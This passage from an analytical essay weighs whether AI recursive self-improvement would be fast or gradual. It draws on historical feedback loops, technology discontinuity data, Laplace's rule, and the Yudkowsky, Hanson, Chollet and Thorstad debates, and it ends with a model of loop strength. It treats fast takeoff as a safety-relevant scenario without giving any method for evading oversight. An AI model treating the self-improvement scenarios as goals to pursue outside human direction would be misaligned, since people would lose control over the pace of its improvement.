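Yudkowsky thought the outcome would have been different if each mouse click had raised Engelbart's IQ by one point, or if the tool had been a mind that could take over more and more of the outside world's intellectual work. Hanson's point about small insights would still apply to such a mind, but the mind could look for those insights itself instead of waiting for users to find them.

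## What a list of gradual cases can prove

Most of the feedback loops in the list, from the eye to Engelbart's laboratory, were slow, and the faster ones soon stopped. This pattern doesn't establish that the next loop will probably be slow too, because nobody has drawn a random sample of feedback loops. Generalizing from these cases is like using an opinion poll to draw conclusions about people outside the sample, which works only if the pollster chose the respondents fairly.

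### Which loops people remember

People who compile lists of feedback loops choose ones they know about, and slow loops are easier to know about. Farming spread over millennia and left seeds, tools and ruins for archaeologists to study. Forest fires and bank runs also feed on themselves, but they end within days or weeks, and hardly anyone thinks of them as precedents for technological change. Loops that die out after two rounds usually leave no record, which creates a bias in the other direction, and nobody knows which bias is larger.

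AI Impacts' claim that positive feedback loops are common but very rarely dominate events has the same weakness. Grace (2018) presented it as one of a collection of arguments in *Will AI see sudden progress?*, without any counts, and one reader asked how common, how rare and how dominant such loops were supposed to be. The same reader gave the example of someone who tips back too far in a chair. The fall feeds on itself until the chair hits the floor, so the loop runs as far as it can, but the world stays the same because a falling chair matters to hardly anyone. Many loops fail to dominate events for this reason, which has nothing to do with their speed.

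### Counting jumps in technology

AI Impacts did count a related phenomenon, discontinuities in technological progress. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, expanded until 2020) looked for technologies whose progress might have jumped and compared each new record with the previous trend. Suppose a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and was rising by 2 units a year, and an invention now takes it to 800. The extra 200 units would have taken 100 years at the earlier rate but took only five, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

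The researchers examined 38 trends. Twenty had at least one jump of ten years or more, and fifteen had one of a hundred years or more. Twelve trends had a jump of a hundred years or more that was also "robust", meaning the earlier trend was clear enough for the jump to stand out. Ten events caused all of these robust jumps.

| Event | What jumped | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
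| SS *Great Eastern* | Size of ships | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | Speed of crossing | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | Length of bridge spans | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 |
| Paris Gun | Altitude of a man-made object | 227 |
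| Intercontinental ballistic missile | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| A ceramic called YBa2Cu3O7 | Highest temperature of a superconductor | 140 |

These events are weak evidence about feedback loops, because most of the jumps seem to have had other causes. Grace (2020) explains in *Discontinuous progress in history* that aircraft had been getting faster for years before 1919, but could not affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. The first to cross nonstop was about four times as fast as the fastest liner. The *Great Eastern* was apparently so large because its engineer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, thought a giant ship was a good idea.

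Changes in the growth rate are closer to what a strong feedback loop would produce. Grace found sharp changes in growth rate in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of these, at least one change coincided with a jump. The record temperature for superconductors, materials that carry current without resistance, rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the jump in 1987 and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. Grace calls the pattern a quick observation that needs checking.

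Twelve trends out of 38 is 32 percent, but the researchers had picked trends that seemed likely to jump, so this is at best a loose upper limit for technology in general. Even so, Grace concluded that large jumps were more common than she had thought. She had assumed they were rare because good examples were hard to find, but the team later found many where it wasn't looking. People who conclude that runaway feedback loops are rare because they can't think of many may be making the same mistake.

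In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, Nuño Sempere tried to reduce the selection problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list. He judged that 12 (24 percent) had shown a big discontinuity, and guessed that a stricter investigation would confirm about four. AI Impacts had already studied eight of the 50 and found large, robust jumps in three. Sempere relied mostly on Wikipedia articles and his own judgement, so his figures are rough. Someone could study feedback loops the same way, using a list that other people had compiled for another purpose, but nobody seems to have done so.

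### Exceptions to the rule

Hanson allows two exceptions in *Value Explosions Are Rare*: explosions that destroy value and the growth of the world economy as a whole. Destructive explosions are more common than other kinds, probably in part because their fuel already exists. A forest takes decades to grow, but a fire only has to release the energy stored in the wood, so it can spread until the wood runs out.

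The second exception is a problem for any list of slow technologies. Farming, steam power, machine tools and computer chips are all parts of the world economy. Individual technologies usually run into diminishing returns, yet the economy as a whole sped up over the long run because new technologies took over as old ones slowed down. A forecast based on individual technologies would have missed this acceleration. A sceptic also gets many slow cases by listing the technologies separately, but would get a single case that accelerated by listing only the world economy.

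Nuclear fission and the human lineage are two more possible exceptions. The chain reaction in the Chicago pile doubled in a minute or two, and the one in a bomb doubles far faster. Fission also powers reactors, so it is not only a destructive explosion. It is a counterexample to the claim that feedback loops are always slow, but it doesn't show that a recursive process can be fast, because the neutrons do not raise the loop gain. Human culture came to dominate the planet, but this took hundreds of thousands of years. It therefore contradicts the claim that feedback loops never dominate and fits the claim that they are slow. The number of exceptions depends on which claim the sceptic is defending.

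### The survival of the Earth

Newman's broadest argument in *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* is that every recursive process in the Earth's history must have reached some limit before it spiralled completely out of control, because the Earth still exists in its current form. This argument does not depend on a list of cases.

One problem with such a list is that it could not include a runaway process that killed everyone, because nobody would have survived to record it. If runaway processes destroyed 999 of a thousand inhabited planets, the people on the last one would still look back on an unbroken record of survival, just as they would if all thousand had been safe. Philosophers disagree about how much anyone can infer from their own existence, but such a record is at least much weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

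The same problem affects the philosopher Nick Bostrom's picture of technological progress, which *A toy model for technological existential risk* describes. Inventors draw balls blindly from an urn. White balls are relatively harmless technologies, and black balls are technologies that lead to human extinction. Every ball drawn so far has been white, but if one had been black, nobody would be alive to record it.

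This objection applies only to runaways that leave no observers. If the world economy had grown a hundredfold within a year, many people would have survived to write about it, and there is no record of any such event. The past is therefore evidence against runaways that people survive, and a fast takeoff could be one of them.

Another problem is that a limit can be very high. Newman points out that smartphone sales grew explosively from 2010 until about 2015, when the market became saturated, but by then the phones had changed how people lived. The chain reaction in a nuclear bomb also stops by itself, because the explosion blows the material apart, but only after releasing enough energy to destroy a city.

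Some processes do reach their limits early. The size of the Royal Navy's largest warships followed a curve that would have reached infinity in the late 1860s. Growth in ship size apparently stalled around then, and it took about forty years for anyone to build a ship larger than the *Great Eastern*. Every process meets a limit, but that doesn't tell us whether the limit comes before or after an enormous change.

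### The same curve on different time scales

Whether a process looks gradual depends partly on how often someone measures it. The table shows the growth of something that doubles every month.

| Time between measurements | Growth between measurements |
|---|---|
| One hour | 0.1 percent |
| One day | 2.3 percent |
| One month | 100 percent |
| One year | 4,096-fold |

On an hourly chart, each point is barely higher than the last. With one point a year, the same process looks like an explosion.

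Human evolution can look gradual or sudden depending on the timescale used. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* compares the seven million years between the ancestors we share with chimpanzees and modern humans with the 500 million years since the Cambrian. Scaled to the roughly 70 years of AI research, the step from chimpanzee-like ancestors to humans would take about a year. Measured against the 3.8 billion years or so since the origin of life, it would take less than seven weeks. A sceptic of fast takeoff can therefore cite the same step as seven million years of slow change that an opponent cites as a sudden leap late in a long history.

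A commenter on Sempere's post made a related complaint about calling progress continuous in hindsight. With enough data, even the spread of the coronavirus follows a smooth curve. The commenter thought it more useful to ask whether a change was abrupt for the people who had to respond to it, as European progress in shipbuilding would have been for the Aztecs.

### Christiano's doubling test

Christiano expects world output to double over a four-year period before it first doubles in one year, and similarly to double over eight years before it doubles in two. He calls a takeoff slow if it meets this condition. The forecast avoids fixed units of time because it compares growth with earlier growth.

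In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, Christiano (2018) bases his prediction of gradual takeoff on the idea that a worse version of a technology is easier to build and would have almost as large an impact. He thinks this argument has a great historical record, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. But he is not certain that AI will follow the pattern. According to the account of his debate with Yudkowsky, he still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

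AI Impacts applied the test to estimates of past world output and found the same breach between 4000 and 3000 BC that appears in Kremer's population figures. It also found a probable second one between 10,000 and 4000 BC. Output doubled in those 6,000 years, but at the growth rate just before 10,000 BC, doubling would have taken about 45,000 years.

If these uncertain figures are right, the start of farming was a fast takeoff by Christiano's test, although it lasted thousands of years. Even a takeoff that lasts decades is slow by Bostrom's definitions, which are based on calendar time.

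The test can also label very rapid change as slow. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* describes an economy in which AI can fully replace human workers and AI output triples every year. In the table below, human output stays at 100.

| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth since the previous year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 101.2 | |
| 1 | 3.7 | 103.7 | 2.5 percent |
| 2 | 11.1 | 111.1 | 7 percent |
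| 3 | 33.3 | 133.3 | 20 percent |
| 4 | 100 | 200 | 50 percent |
| 5 | 300 | 400 | 100 percent |

Total output almost doubles in the first four years, and a little growth in human output would complete the doubling. The economy then doubles again in a single year. This takeoff counts as slow because the four-year doubling comes first, even though annual growth rises from an ordinary 2.5 percent to 100 percent in only four years.

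A four-year doubling might not give people a clear warning either. In a discussion of *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, one participant took the acceleration of world output up to about 1700 and rescaled it to modern speeds. The result was like US output doubling in 15 years, about as fast as it ever has, and then doubling again in seven. An observer would start to suspect that faster growth had begun only at the end of the second doubling.

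### Laplace's rule

Suppose someone accepts the list of cases and wants to turn it into a probability. A common method is Laplace's rule of succession, which the toy model based on Bostrom's urn also uses. If s of n past cases were explosions, the probability that the next one will be is

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

The rule starts by treating every possible rate of explosions, from 0 to 100 percent, as equally likely. It then weights each rate by how well it predicts the observed cases. If there were no explosions in n cases, a rate of p gets the weight (1 − p)ⁿ, and the weighted average of all the rates is

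∫ p(1 − p)ⁿ dp / ∫ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1 / (n + 2)

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. Twenty is an invented number of cases, but it shows how much the method of counting matters.

| Method of counting | Cases | Explosions | Probability for the next case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every case separately | 20 | 0 | 1 in 22 (4.5 percent) |
| Independent families of cases | 4 | 0 | 1 in 6 (17 percent) |
| Every case, plus one explosion | 21 | 1 | 2 in 23 (9 percent) |
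| Families, plus fission as a fifth | 5 | 1 | 2 in 7 (29 percent) |

The rule assumes that the cases are independent, but the historical ones are not. Eyes, mutation rates, ornaments and arms races all evolve by natural selection, and each round takes at least a generation. If long generations kept one of these processes slow, they kept the others slow too, so the fourth case adds little evidence beyond the first. It may be more reasonable to count four families: biological evolution, human culture, economic growth and toolmaking. Even four may be too many, since the last three all depended on human brains. With two families and no explosions, the estimate rises to 1 in 4.

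Sceptics can fairly object that the rule gives explosions too high a probability, since it starts at 1 in 2 before anyone has looked at a single case. Suppose someone instead starts at 1 in 100, with as much confidence as if they had already seen about a hundred cases. Four cases without an explosion lower this estimate to 1 in 104, and twenty lower it to 1 in 120. With so few cases, the starting assumption affects the answer more than the history does.

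### The reference class problem

Laplace's rule also does not determine which cases belong on the list. The account of Yudkowsky and Christiano's debate calls the resulting argument "reference class tennis". One side says that AI takeoff will be slow because it is an economic transition like farming, and the other says it will be fast because it is an evolutionary step like the one from chimpanzees to humans. The first then compares AI to the computer, which took decades to become useful, and the second compares it to the nuclear bomb. The essay parodies these comparisons by likening AI to a turtle, because computers also have hard shells, and to a tiger, because AI is also dangerous.

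Yudkowsky's preferred comparisons include Bitcoin and the Wright brothers' aeroplane, while Christiano's include chess programs, ships and world output. These examples do not always support the side that uses them. AI Impacts found no jump of more than ten years' progress in the ratings of the best chess programs between 1984 and 2018, which supports Christiano. But its result for the tonnage of Royal Navy warships depended on the assumed growth curve. It found eleven such jumps when it assumed linear or exponential growth, and none when it assumed hyperbolic growth.

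A broad class such as "all feedback loops" contains many cases, but they can be as different as a falling chair and the world economy. A narrow class contains better comparisons, but too few to estimate a frequency. Adding examples does not solve this problem, because someone still has to decide which similarities matter.

Loop gain and cycle time are better grounds for comparison. The historical loops whose rounds took a human generation or longer were all slow in calendar time. Yudkowsky's compiler has short rounds but a low gain, so it soon stops improving. The chain reaction in a nuclear bomb is extremely fast because it has short rounds and a gain well above one. Any loop with both properties is fast for as long as they last, so no list of cases could include a slow one. The gradual cases are mainly useful for finding out what kept their gain low or their rounds long.

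## Differences between AI research and the historical loops

AI research has some of the features that made the historical loops slow, but not others. The table compares it with four earlier cases on six features that affect how strong a loop is or how long each round takes.

| Loop | Time per round | Search | Does the improver improve? | Copying a gain | Outside inputs | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
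| The eye | One generation, often a year | Blind | No | Takes many generations | Mutations, and a way of life that rewards sight | Optics and the animal's needs |
| Human culture | Days to a generation | Partly deliberate | Knowledge and tools do, the brain hardly | Takes months or years of teaching | Food and enough people | None known |
| The economy | About 20 years while growth depended on births | Partly deliberate | Yes, through more people and better tools | Cheap for ideas, expensive for machines | Land and energy | Unknown |
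| Chip design | About two years | Deliberate | Design software does, engineers hardly | Cheap for designs, expensive for factories | Researchers, money and materials | Close for transistor size |
| AI research | Seconds to decades, depending on what changes | Deliberate, with much trial and error | Partly | Almost free for software, but each running copy needs chips | Chips, energy, data, money and people | Unknown |

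### Shorter rounds

AI research can repeat its feedback loop faster than any process that has to wait for a new generation of animals or people. A programmer can change the software around a model and test it the same day, and a laboratory can train a new model in months. In Kremer's model of economic growth, a child needs about twenty years to grow up and contribute new ideas.

Short rounds give AI research less of an advantage over chip design, because AI research partly depends on chip design. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes three loops through which AI could improve AI: better software, better chip technology and the production of more chips. Their time lags differ. New software can run on existing chips, but a new chip has to be manufactured, and making more chips may require new factories. The software loop's short rounds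 lead to a fast takeoff only if that loop can continue on roughly the same hardware, and Ord doubts that it can.

### Blind and deliberate search

AI researchers can plan several steps ahead, whereas Lenski's bacteria depended on earlier chance mutations before they could evolve to use citrate. Planning makes AI research faster than biological evolution, but it gives AI researchers no advantage over toolmakers and chip designers, who also planned ahead.

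Deliberate search also needs a way to tell whether a change is an improvement. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) call this the evaluation problem in *From AGI to ASI*, a report mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind. A Go program can improve by playing against itself because the rules determine who won. Nobody has an equally quick and reliable test of general intelligence, especially above the human level. Genewein and colleagues warn that self-improvement may stall or make the systems worse if testing cannot keep up. EURISKO had a small version of this problem with the heuristic that credited itself with other heuristics' discoveries.

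*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that systems trained on their own output without any outside signal get worse instead of taking off. It adds that current systems lack research taste, the ability to choose problems worth working on. Deliberate search is therefore a clear advantage where results are easy to check, such as in making code run faster. The survey leaves open whether deliberate search is also an advantage for improving general ability.

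### Yudkowsky's reply to Hanson

On 8 September 1998, Yudkowsky replied to the three lessons Hanson had drawn from human intelligence. He argued that the human case differs in structure from a seed AI, because evolution improved humans ("A" optimized by "B"), while a seed AI would improve itself ("C" optimized by "C"). Even if people took control of their own genes, so that A and B influenced each other, he expected a very different course from that of a system that optimizes itself.

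In his view, each gain in a seed AI's intelligence either makes it efficient enough to produce the next gain or does not. Progress would therefore be either very easy or very hard, and rarely in between, so he predicted long bottlenecks and sudden jumps. Slow, steady improvement would occur only while people worked on the program or gave it more computing power. He accepted that Hanson's lessons applied to human genetic evolution over the past 50,000 years, but over longer periods he saw long stability and sudden leaps. He also thought writing and printing had each sharply shortened the time scale of change.

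Yudkowsky's "either, or" corresponds to a loop gain above or below one. He was right that few processes would have a gain of exactly one, but a gain slightly above one doesn't have to cause a sudden jump. The reaction in the Chicago pile had a gain of about 1.0006 and took a minute or two to double, even though an average round lasted only about a tenth of a second. People can also keep a process steady by adding whatever it lacks, as chip makers did for over forty years by hiring more researchers.

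*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) credits Yudkowsky with the idea that recursive self-improvement must increase a system's capacity to improve, not just its performance at tasks. By this standard, human culture is an intermediate case. In *The intelligence explosion revisited*, Jebari and Lundborg (2018) distinguish intelligence, an individual's mental capacity, from "techne", a more general ability to solve problems, for example with tools. Culture greatly increased people's techne, including their ability to make further discoveries, but left their brains much the same.

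AI research in 2026 is also a mixed case. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that until 2023, people at the company wrote code and documents much as at any other technology company. They then began to copy short pieces of code from chatbots, and from 2025 coding agents wrote and edited entire files. People still choose the research goals and decide which models to train. Chip makers supply the hardware, and customers and investors pay for it.

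AI systems (A in Yudkowsky's terms) now help the laboratories and their suppliers (B) to improve AI systems, but this is still not a system optimizing itself (C optimizing C). Yudkowsky wrote that there would be a long period like this, "while we add more computers and fiddle continuously with the code". His argument for sudden jumps therefore doesn't apply to present AI research, although it could apply later if people do a small enough share of the work.

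Some people in the industry expect AI research to become automated from end to end. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, predicted this in May 2026 in *Import AI 455*, though he described it as a reluctant view because the implications were so large (Clark, 2026). The survey points out that limited self-improvement under human direction is arguably what leading laboratories already do, and that none of the known theoretical barriers limits how much it could achieve. Whether the improver is itself improved could turn out to be the most important difference from the historical loops, but it doesn't settle the matter yet, because people still do part of the improving and nobody knows how the loop will behave without them.

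### Genes, culture and division of labour

Genewein and colleagues take the comparison with human evolution further by matching three of its mechanisms to three kinds of AI self-improvement.

Genetic self-improvement changes the instructions for building a system, which are genes in humans and code, training methods and chip designs in AI. These instructions determine how capable a system could become with ideal data and enough computing power, and how efficiently it uses both. Human genes change slowly, but programmers and AI systems can edit code quickly and precisely. Genewein and colleagues therefore think this mechanism could matter much more for AI than it has for humans since our species appeared.

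The second kind, which they call memetic, corresponds to cultural evolution. A system produces something that saves it or others work later, such as a proof, a software tool or a set of notes. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself, improved this way. Before each move, it searched possible continuations and usually found a better move than its neural network would have picked alone. It then trained the network on the results, so later searches started from better guesses. The program became superhuman although its design stayed the same.

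Cooperative self-improvement comes from division of labour. Specialists produce more with the same resources, and the group can use the surplus to grow and support further specialists. Genewein and colleagues give the example of Einstein, who could not have developed general relativity if he had needed to hunt or farm for his food, even with every earlier physics text. Groups of AI agents currently gain more from working in parallel than from specializing, because the agents are often the same model with different instructions. It is unclear whether division of labour will become important for AI.

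Human genes changed too slowly to keep up with culture. AI is faster than the human lineage because a laboratory can change a model's design and its training data in the same round. AI's advantage is smaller for the cultural mechanism. Language models already learn from most of what people have written, and AlphaZero could generate unlimited useful practice games only because its games have exact rules. The comparison with the historical loops also doesn't determine whether the loop gain is above one. Genewein and colleagues consider it possible that self-improvement will fizzle out quickly or that its need for resources will explode.

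### Harder problems and more researchers

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, David Thorstad gives five reasons for doubt. The first is that an extraordinary claim about growth needs extraordinary evidence, which he thinks nobody has supplied. The others are that ideas become harder to find, bottlenecks slow the whole process, physical limits exist, and large increases in computing power bring only modest gains in intelligence.

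Thorstad compares research to fishing in a deep pond, where the first fish are near the surface and easy to catch, and the rest live deeper and are harder to fool. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs, but by the 2000s the same amount led to less than one. Thorstad argues that AI systems doing research would face the same difficulty, because it comes from the problem rather than from the researcher. Even a small decline in research productivity would add up over many rounds of research.

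Genewein and colleagues agree that AI research probably gets harder, but they point out that AI researchers would be much easier to add than human ones. The 18-fold increase in researchers behind Moore's law took over forty years, and each of them needed years of training. A laboratory could run about 20 times as many copies of an AI researcher within hours by taking computers away from other work, or within weeks by installing new ones. They also estimate that effective computing power, which takes better software into account, grows about tenfold a year:

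1.5 (cheaper hardware) × 2.5 (more spending) × 3 (better algorithms) ≈ 11

If effective computing power grows tenfold a year, an 18-fold increase takes about 15 months. But part of that growth comes from higher spending, which does not make each copy cheaper. Without the added spending, effective computing power grows 4.5-fold a year, and it would take about 23 months before 18 times as many copies could run at the same cost.

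Over the history of Moore's law, each doubling of the number of transistors needed, on average, only about 14 percent more researchers than the one before. If twice as many transistors could run twice as many equally good AI researchers, the supply of researchers would grow much faster than the difficulty of the work. Thorstad is right that AI cannot make the easy discoveries last, but progress could still speed up if the number of researchers grew quickly enough.

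This calculation assumes that copies are as useful as new colleagues. When the philosopher Cameron Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson introduced their reply to Thorstad in a forum post, *Rebooting the singularity*, a commenter objected that copies bring no new ideas or training. Kirk-Giannini asked readers to imagine duplicating Ava, a talented engineer. Her copies could learn new skills, while a company that keeps hiring eventually has to accept less talented people. The commenter agreed that a few Avas would be useful but thought that a company made up only of Avas would share all her blind spots. In Jones's model of research, the exponent a measures the loss from duplication, and nobody knows its value for AI researchers.

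AI research moves faster than any of the historical loops because AI systems cost little to copy. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (Foundation for American Innovation, February 2026) predicted that within a year or two the effective workforce of each leading American laboratory would grow from a few thousand to tens of thousands, and then to hundreds of thousands.

### Bottlenecks outside the loop

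More researchers help only with the part of the work that researchers do. Suppose that a share s of the time goes to work that cannot speed up, and that everything else becomes a thousand times as fast. The whole process then becomes faster by a factor of

1 / (s + (1 − s) / 1,000)

If s is 10 percent, the result is about 10, and if s is 50 percent, it is about 2. Thorstad applies this argument to algorithms, whose many parts may not all be improvable, and to hardware, which requires mines, factories and a lot of energy. Genewein and colleagues add that AI researchers would have to wait for the results of ever larger experiments, even if they could think at superhuman speed.

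François Chollet, who created the deep learning library Keras, made a broader version of this argument in his 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". Yudkowsky answered it in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), which quotes the essay at length. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded.)

Chollet denied that general intelligence exists. He argued that a mind works well only for certain problems, in a certain body and environment, and cited the "no free lunch" theorem, by which no method beats chance across all possible problems. Yudkowsky replied that most of those possible problems contain no patterns, whereas the real world is full of them, so some methods work far more widely than others. He gave the example of humans, who can walk on the Moon although they did not evolve there. He agreed that a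 mind needs experience but saw no reason it should need decades of it.

Chollet also pointed out that people with exceptionally high IQs do not take over the world or solve all its major problems. Yudkowsky answered that all human brains have nearly the same design and size, so differences between people are weak evidence about what a much larger or faster mind could do. Someone who had seen only chimpanzees could likewise conclude, wrongly, that no animal would ever build a rocket.

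According to Chollet, civilization as a whole creates technology, and individual brains were never an important bottleneck in designing AI. Yudkowsky gave two counterexamples from games. In 1999, Garry Kasparov won a chess game against thousands of players who discussed their moves online. In three days, the program AlphaGo Zero surpassed everything people had learned about Go. The Go example applies less well to AI research, where researchers have no exact rules to practise with and can wait months to find out whether an idea works.

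His thought experiment about faster researchers is better. He guessed that if AI researchers could think a thousand times as fast but had no better computers, progress might be 50 times as fast. The formula above then implies that only about 2 percent of their work cannot speed up, assuming that they keep working in the same way, though Yudkowsky expected them to switch to smaller, quicker experiments. He and Chollet therefore disagree mostly about the size of s, which neither measured.

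Chollet listed other systems that improve themselves, including robots that build better robots, empires that use their armies to conquer more territory, and investors who reinvest their profits. He argued that bottlenecks and counter-reactions eventually stop all such systems. Yudkowsky replied that a nuclear weapon also contains a feedback loop, so a list of slow loops does not show that the next one will be slow. He added that intelligent agents look for ways around bottlenecks, which is why the world economy did not stop growing when it ran short of some input. He also argued that a limit can be too high to offer any protection.

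Chollet also saw coordination as an obstacle, arguing that a brain with smarter parts has more trouble coordinating them and that scientists need ever longer training as knowledge grows. Yudkowsky asked why coordination problems in the brain had not kept humans from becoming smarter than chimpanzees. He thought the need for longer training was partly due to human brains, since every child has to start learning from scratch while a computer can copy knowledge from another computer.

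Finally, Chollet claimed that self-improving systems make roughly linear progress in practice. Physics, he wrote, advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950. Yudkowsky broadly agreed about recent science and blamed badly run institutions, but he pointed to world output as an obvious case of exponential growth. World output is a counterexample to Chollet's claim that no complex real-world system grows exponentially. It is a weaker answer to his point about bottlenecks, because the economy kept growing partly by adding people, land and energy. Chollet's evidence is not strong either, since there is no agreed unit for progress in physics.

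Chollet later stated his position more moderately in the interview *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*. He accepted that people can speed up any kind of problem-solving, but said that improving one part of a system turns another part into the bottleneck. In May 2026, the journalist Derek Thompson quoted him as saying that AI still "cannot operate without supervision". If so, the people who supervise AI are part of s, though their share could shrink as the systems become more reliable.

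The need for outside inputs makes a takeoff within months less likely, because new chip factories and power plants take years to build. Growth in these inputs can also make AI progress look more self-sustaining than it is. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models AI progress as a baseline that depends on inputs such as computing power and human effort, multiplied by feedback from AI itself. More spending raises the baseline and speeds up progress without necessarily making the loop self-sustaining. Rapid progress is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a loop gain above one.

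### Adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" that AI will change society slowly because people and organizations take time to adopt it. In slides from their newsletter of the same name, Narayanan divides the process into stages. A language model is an invention, and a code editor that uses it is an innovation. The technology then spreads as individuals begin to make simple apps with it and later adapt how they work.

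In 2025, the technical publisher O'Reilly reported Narayanan's evidence that adoption lags behind what AI can do. On a given day, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT's free users and fewer than 7 percent of its paying users were using OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. Narayanan identified the bottleneck as learning new skills and changing routines, and he did not expect recursive self-improvement to be an exception.

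Narayanan left more room for an exception in a July 2026 talk to machine learning researchers in Seoul. In AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he calls the framework correct and useful "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement. But he does not seem to expect one soon, since he titled part of the talk "Why I'm not losing sleep over recursive self-improvement".

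*AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 essay that repeats many of the points in Scott Alexander's earlier "AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology", attributes the popularity of Narayanan and Kapoor's view mainly to wishful thinking. That may be true of some readers, but it doesn't show that the view is wrong. Technologik's *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* more usefully distinguishes how fast models improve from how fast they change the economy, which depends much more on adoption.

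AI laboratories are among the first users of their own models. They can adopt a better coding agent without waiting for hospitals or law firms to do the same, just as engineers could improve electric motors before factory owners rebuilt their factories. Slow adoption elsewhere still affects the laboratories, because they need customers and investors to pay for more chips. It therefore delays the economic effects of AI but does not by itself determine how fast AI can improve. That also depends on how much progress the laboratories can make with the computers they already have.

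### Distance to the ceiling

Chip designers can roughly tell how close they are to one limit, the size of an atom. Thorstad notes that the best circuits use transistors only about ten times as wide as a typical atom. AI researchers have no such measure for intelligence. Thorstad suggests that some algorithms may already be close to the best possible, since computer scientists have worked on them for decades, but he doesn't show that they are.

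Thorstad's last argument is that adding computing power brings diminishing gains. Neil Thompson and colleagues studied chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the search for oil. In each case, exponential growth in computing power led to only linear gains in performance. Thorstad adds that the number of transistors on the best chips rose 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent.

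The strength of this argument depends on how ability is measured, because chess and Go ratings are logarithmic and hide exponential growth in playing strength. A linear gain can also have a large effect if it makes a system able to replace a human researcher. Genewein and colleagues cite more recent evidence from the International AI Safety Report, which found that progress had sped up on many AI benchmarks and that some were saturated. This could mean that abilities have grown faster than linearly over time, though it does not show how much computing power each gain required.

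Genewein and colleagues also describe a possible limit called the abstraction barrier. They doubt that a modern language model trained only on science from before Newton could arrive at general relativity, because it would lack concepts such as universal gravitation and electromagnetism. Present models may likewise be unable to go far beyond the concepts in their training data. If they need physical experiments to form new concepts, progress would slow to the speed of those experiments. But many fast copies could still achieve more than any human organization, even if each copy stayed near human level.

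How high the ceiling has to be also depends on the claim being made. Thorstad argues against growth that continues until machines are many times more intelligent than people. In their reply, Kirk-Giannini and Davidson defend a weaker version of the hypothesis, which they consider nearly as worrying for safety and much easier to support. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* similarly rates the most extreme scenarios as highly improbable but finds it credible that recursive self-improvement could bring changes that matter for safety within a short time. A ceiling well above the human level would rule out only some of the extreme scenarios. Without an estimate of the ceiling's height, this feature does not settle whether AI will be faster or slower than the historical loops.

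## How strong the AI research loop is so far

Rough measurements now exist of how much progress in AI speeds up further AI research, though nobody knows how far AI can improve. Outside investigators estimate that the pace of progress at Anthropic roughly doubled within a year, mainly because of AI. None of the gradual historical cases sped up that quickly. The available figures still suggest that the feedback loop is too weak to keep progress accelerating without more people and computing power, though it is getting stronger.

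### Two feedback paths

Cunningham and colleagues describe AI research as two parallel feedback paths. Both start from algorithmic efficiency, A, which rises when researchers need less computing power to train a model to a given level of ability. On the first path, past discoveries affect how quickly researchers make new ones. This is Jones's model, with an elasticity of 1 − b, where b measures how much harder new ideas become to find. On the second, better algorithms make models more capable, and more capable models speed up the search for better algorithms.

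Suppose that a 1 percent rise in A makes models q percent more capable, and that a 1 percent rise in capability speeds up the improvement of A by p percent. Acceleration sustains itself if

(1 − b) + p × q > 1

which is the same as p × q > b. The help from better models has to outweigh the growing difficulty of the research.

To estimate p, Cunningham and colleagues split it into two steps. More capable models add to research effort, which combines people, AI researchers and computing power for experiments. Research effort then produces better algorithms. If x is the elasticity of the first step and a that of the second, the condition becomes

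(a / b) × x × q > 1

The left side is the strength of the loop through the models, and one is again the threshold.

### The 15 percent threshold

The ratio a/b is the return to research, or how many times algorithmic efficiency doubles when research effort doubles once. Cunningham and colleagues set it at 1, because algorithmic efficiency, the number of researchers and computing power for experiments have all roughly tripled each year.

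They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research group Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. Models trained with twice as much computing power score about 4.5 points higher. If doubling algorithmic efficiency has the same effect, q is 6.5. The loop therefore crosses the threshold when

x > 1 / 6.5 ≈ 0.15

so each additional point on the index must raise research productivity by at least 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point more than Opus 4.7. Switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research 15 percent more productive.

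There is almost no direct evidence on x. As a rough check, Cunningham and colleagues used a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them four times as productive. They compared this with February 2025, when Anthropic released its coding agent Claude Code and studies had not clearly shown any benefit from AI. The best Claude model at that time scored 16 points less than Opus 4.8. The gain per point is then

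4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09

or 9 percent. Multiplying the three factors gives a loop strength of a little under 0.6.

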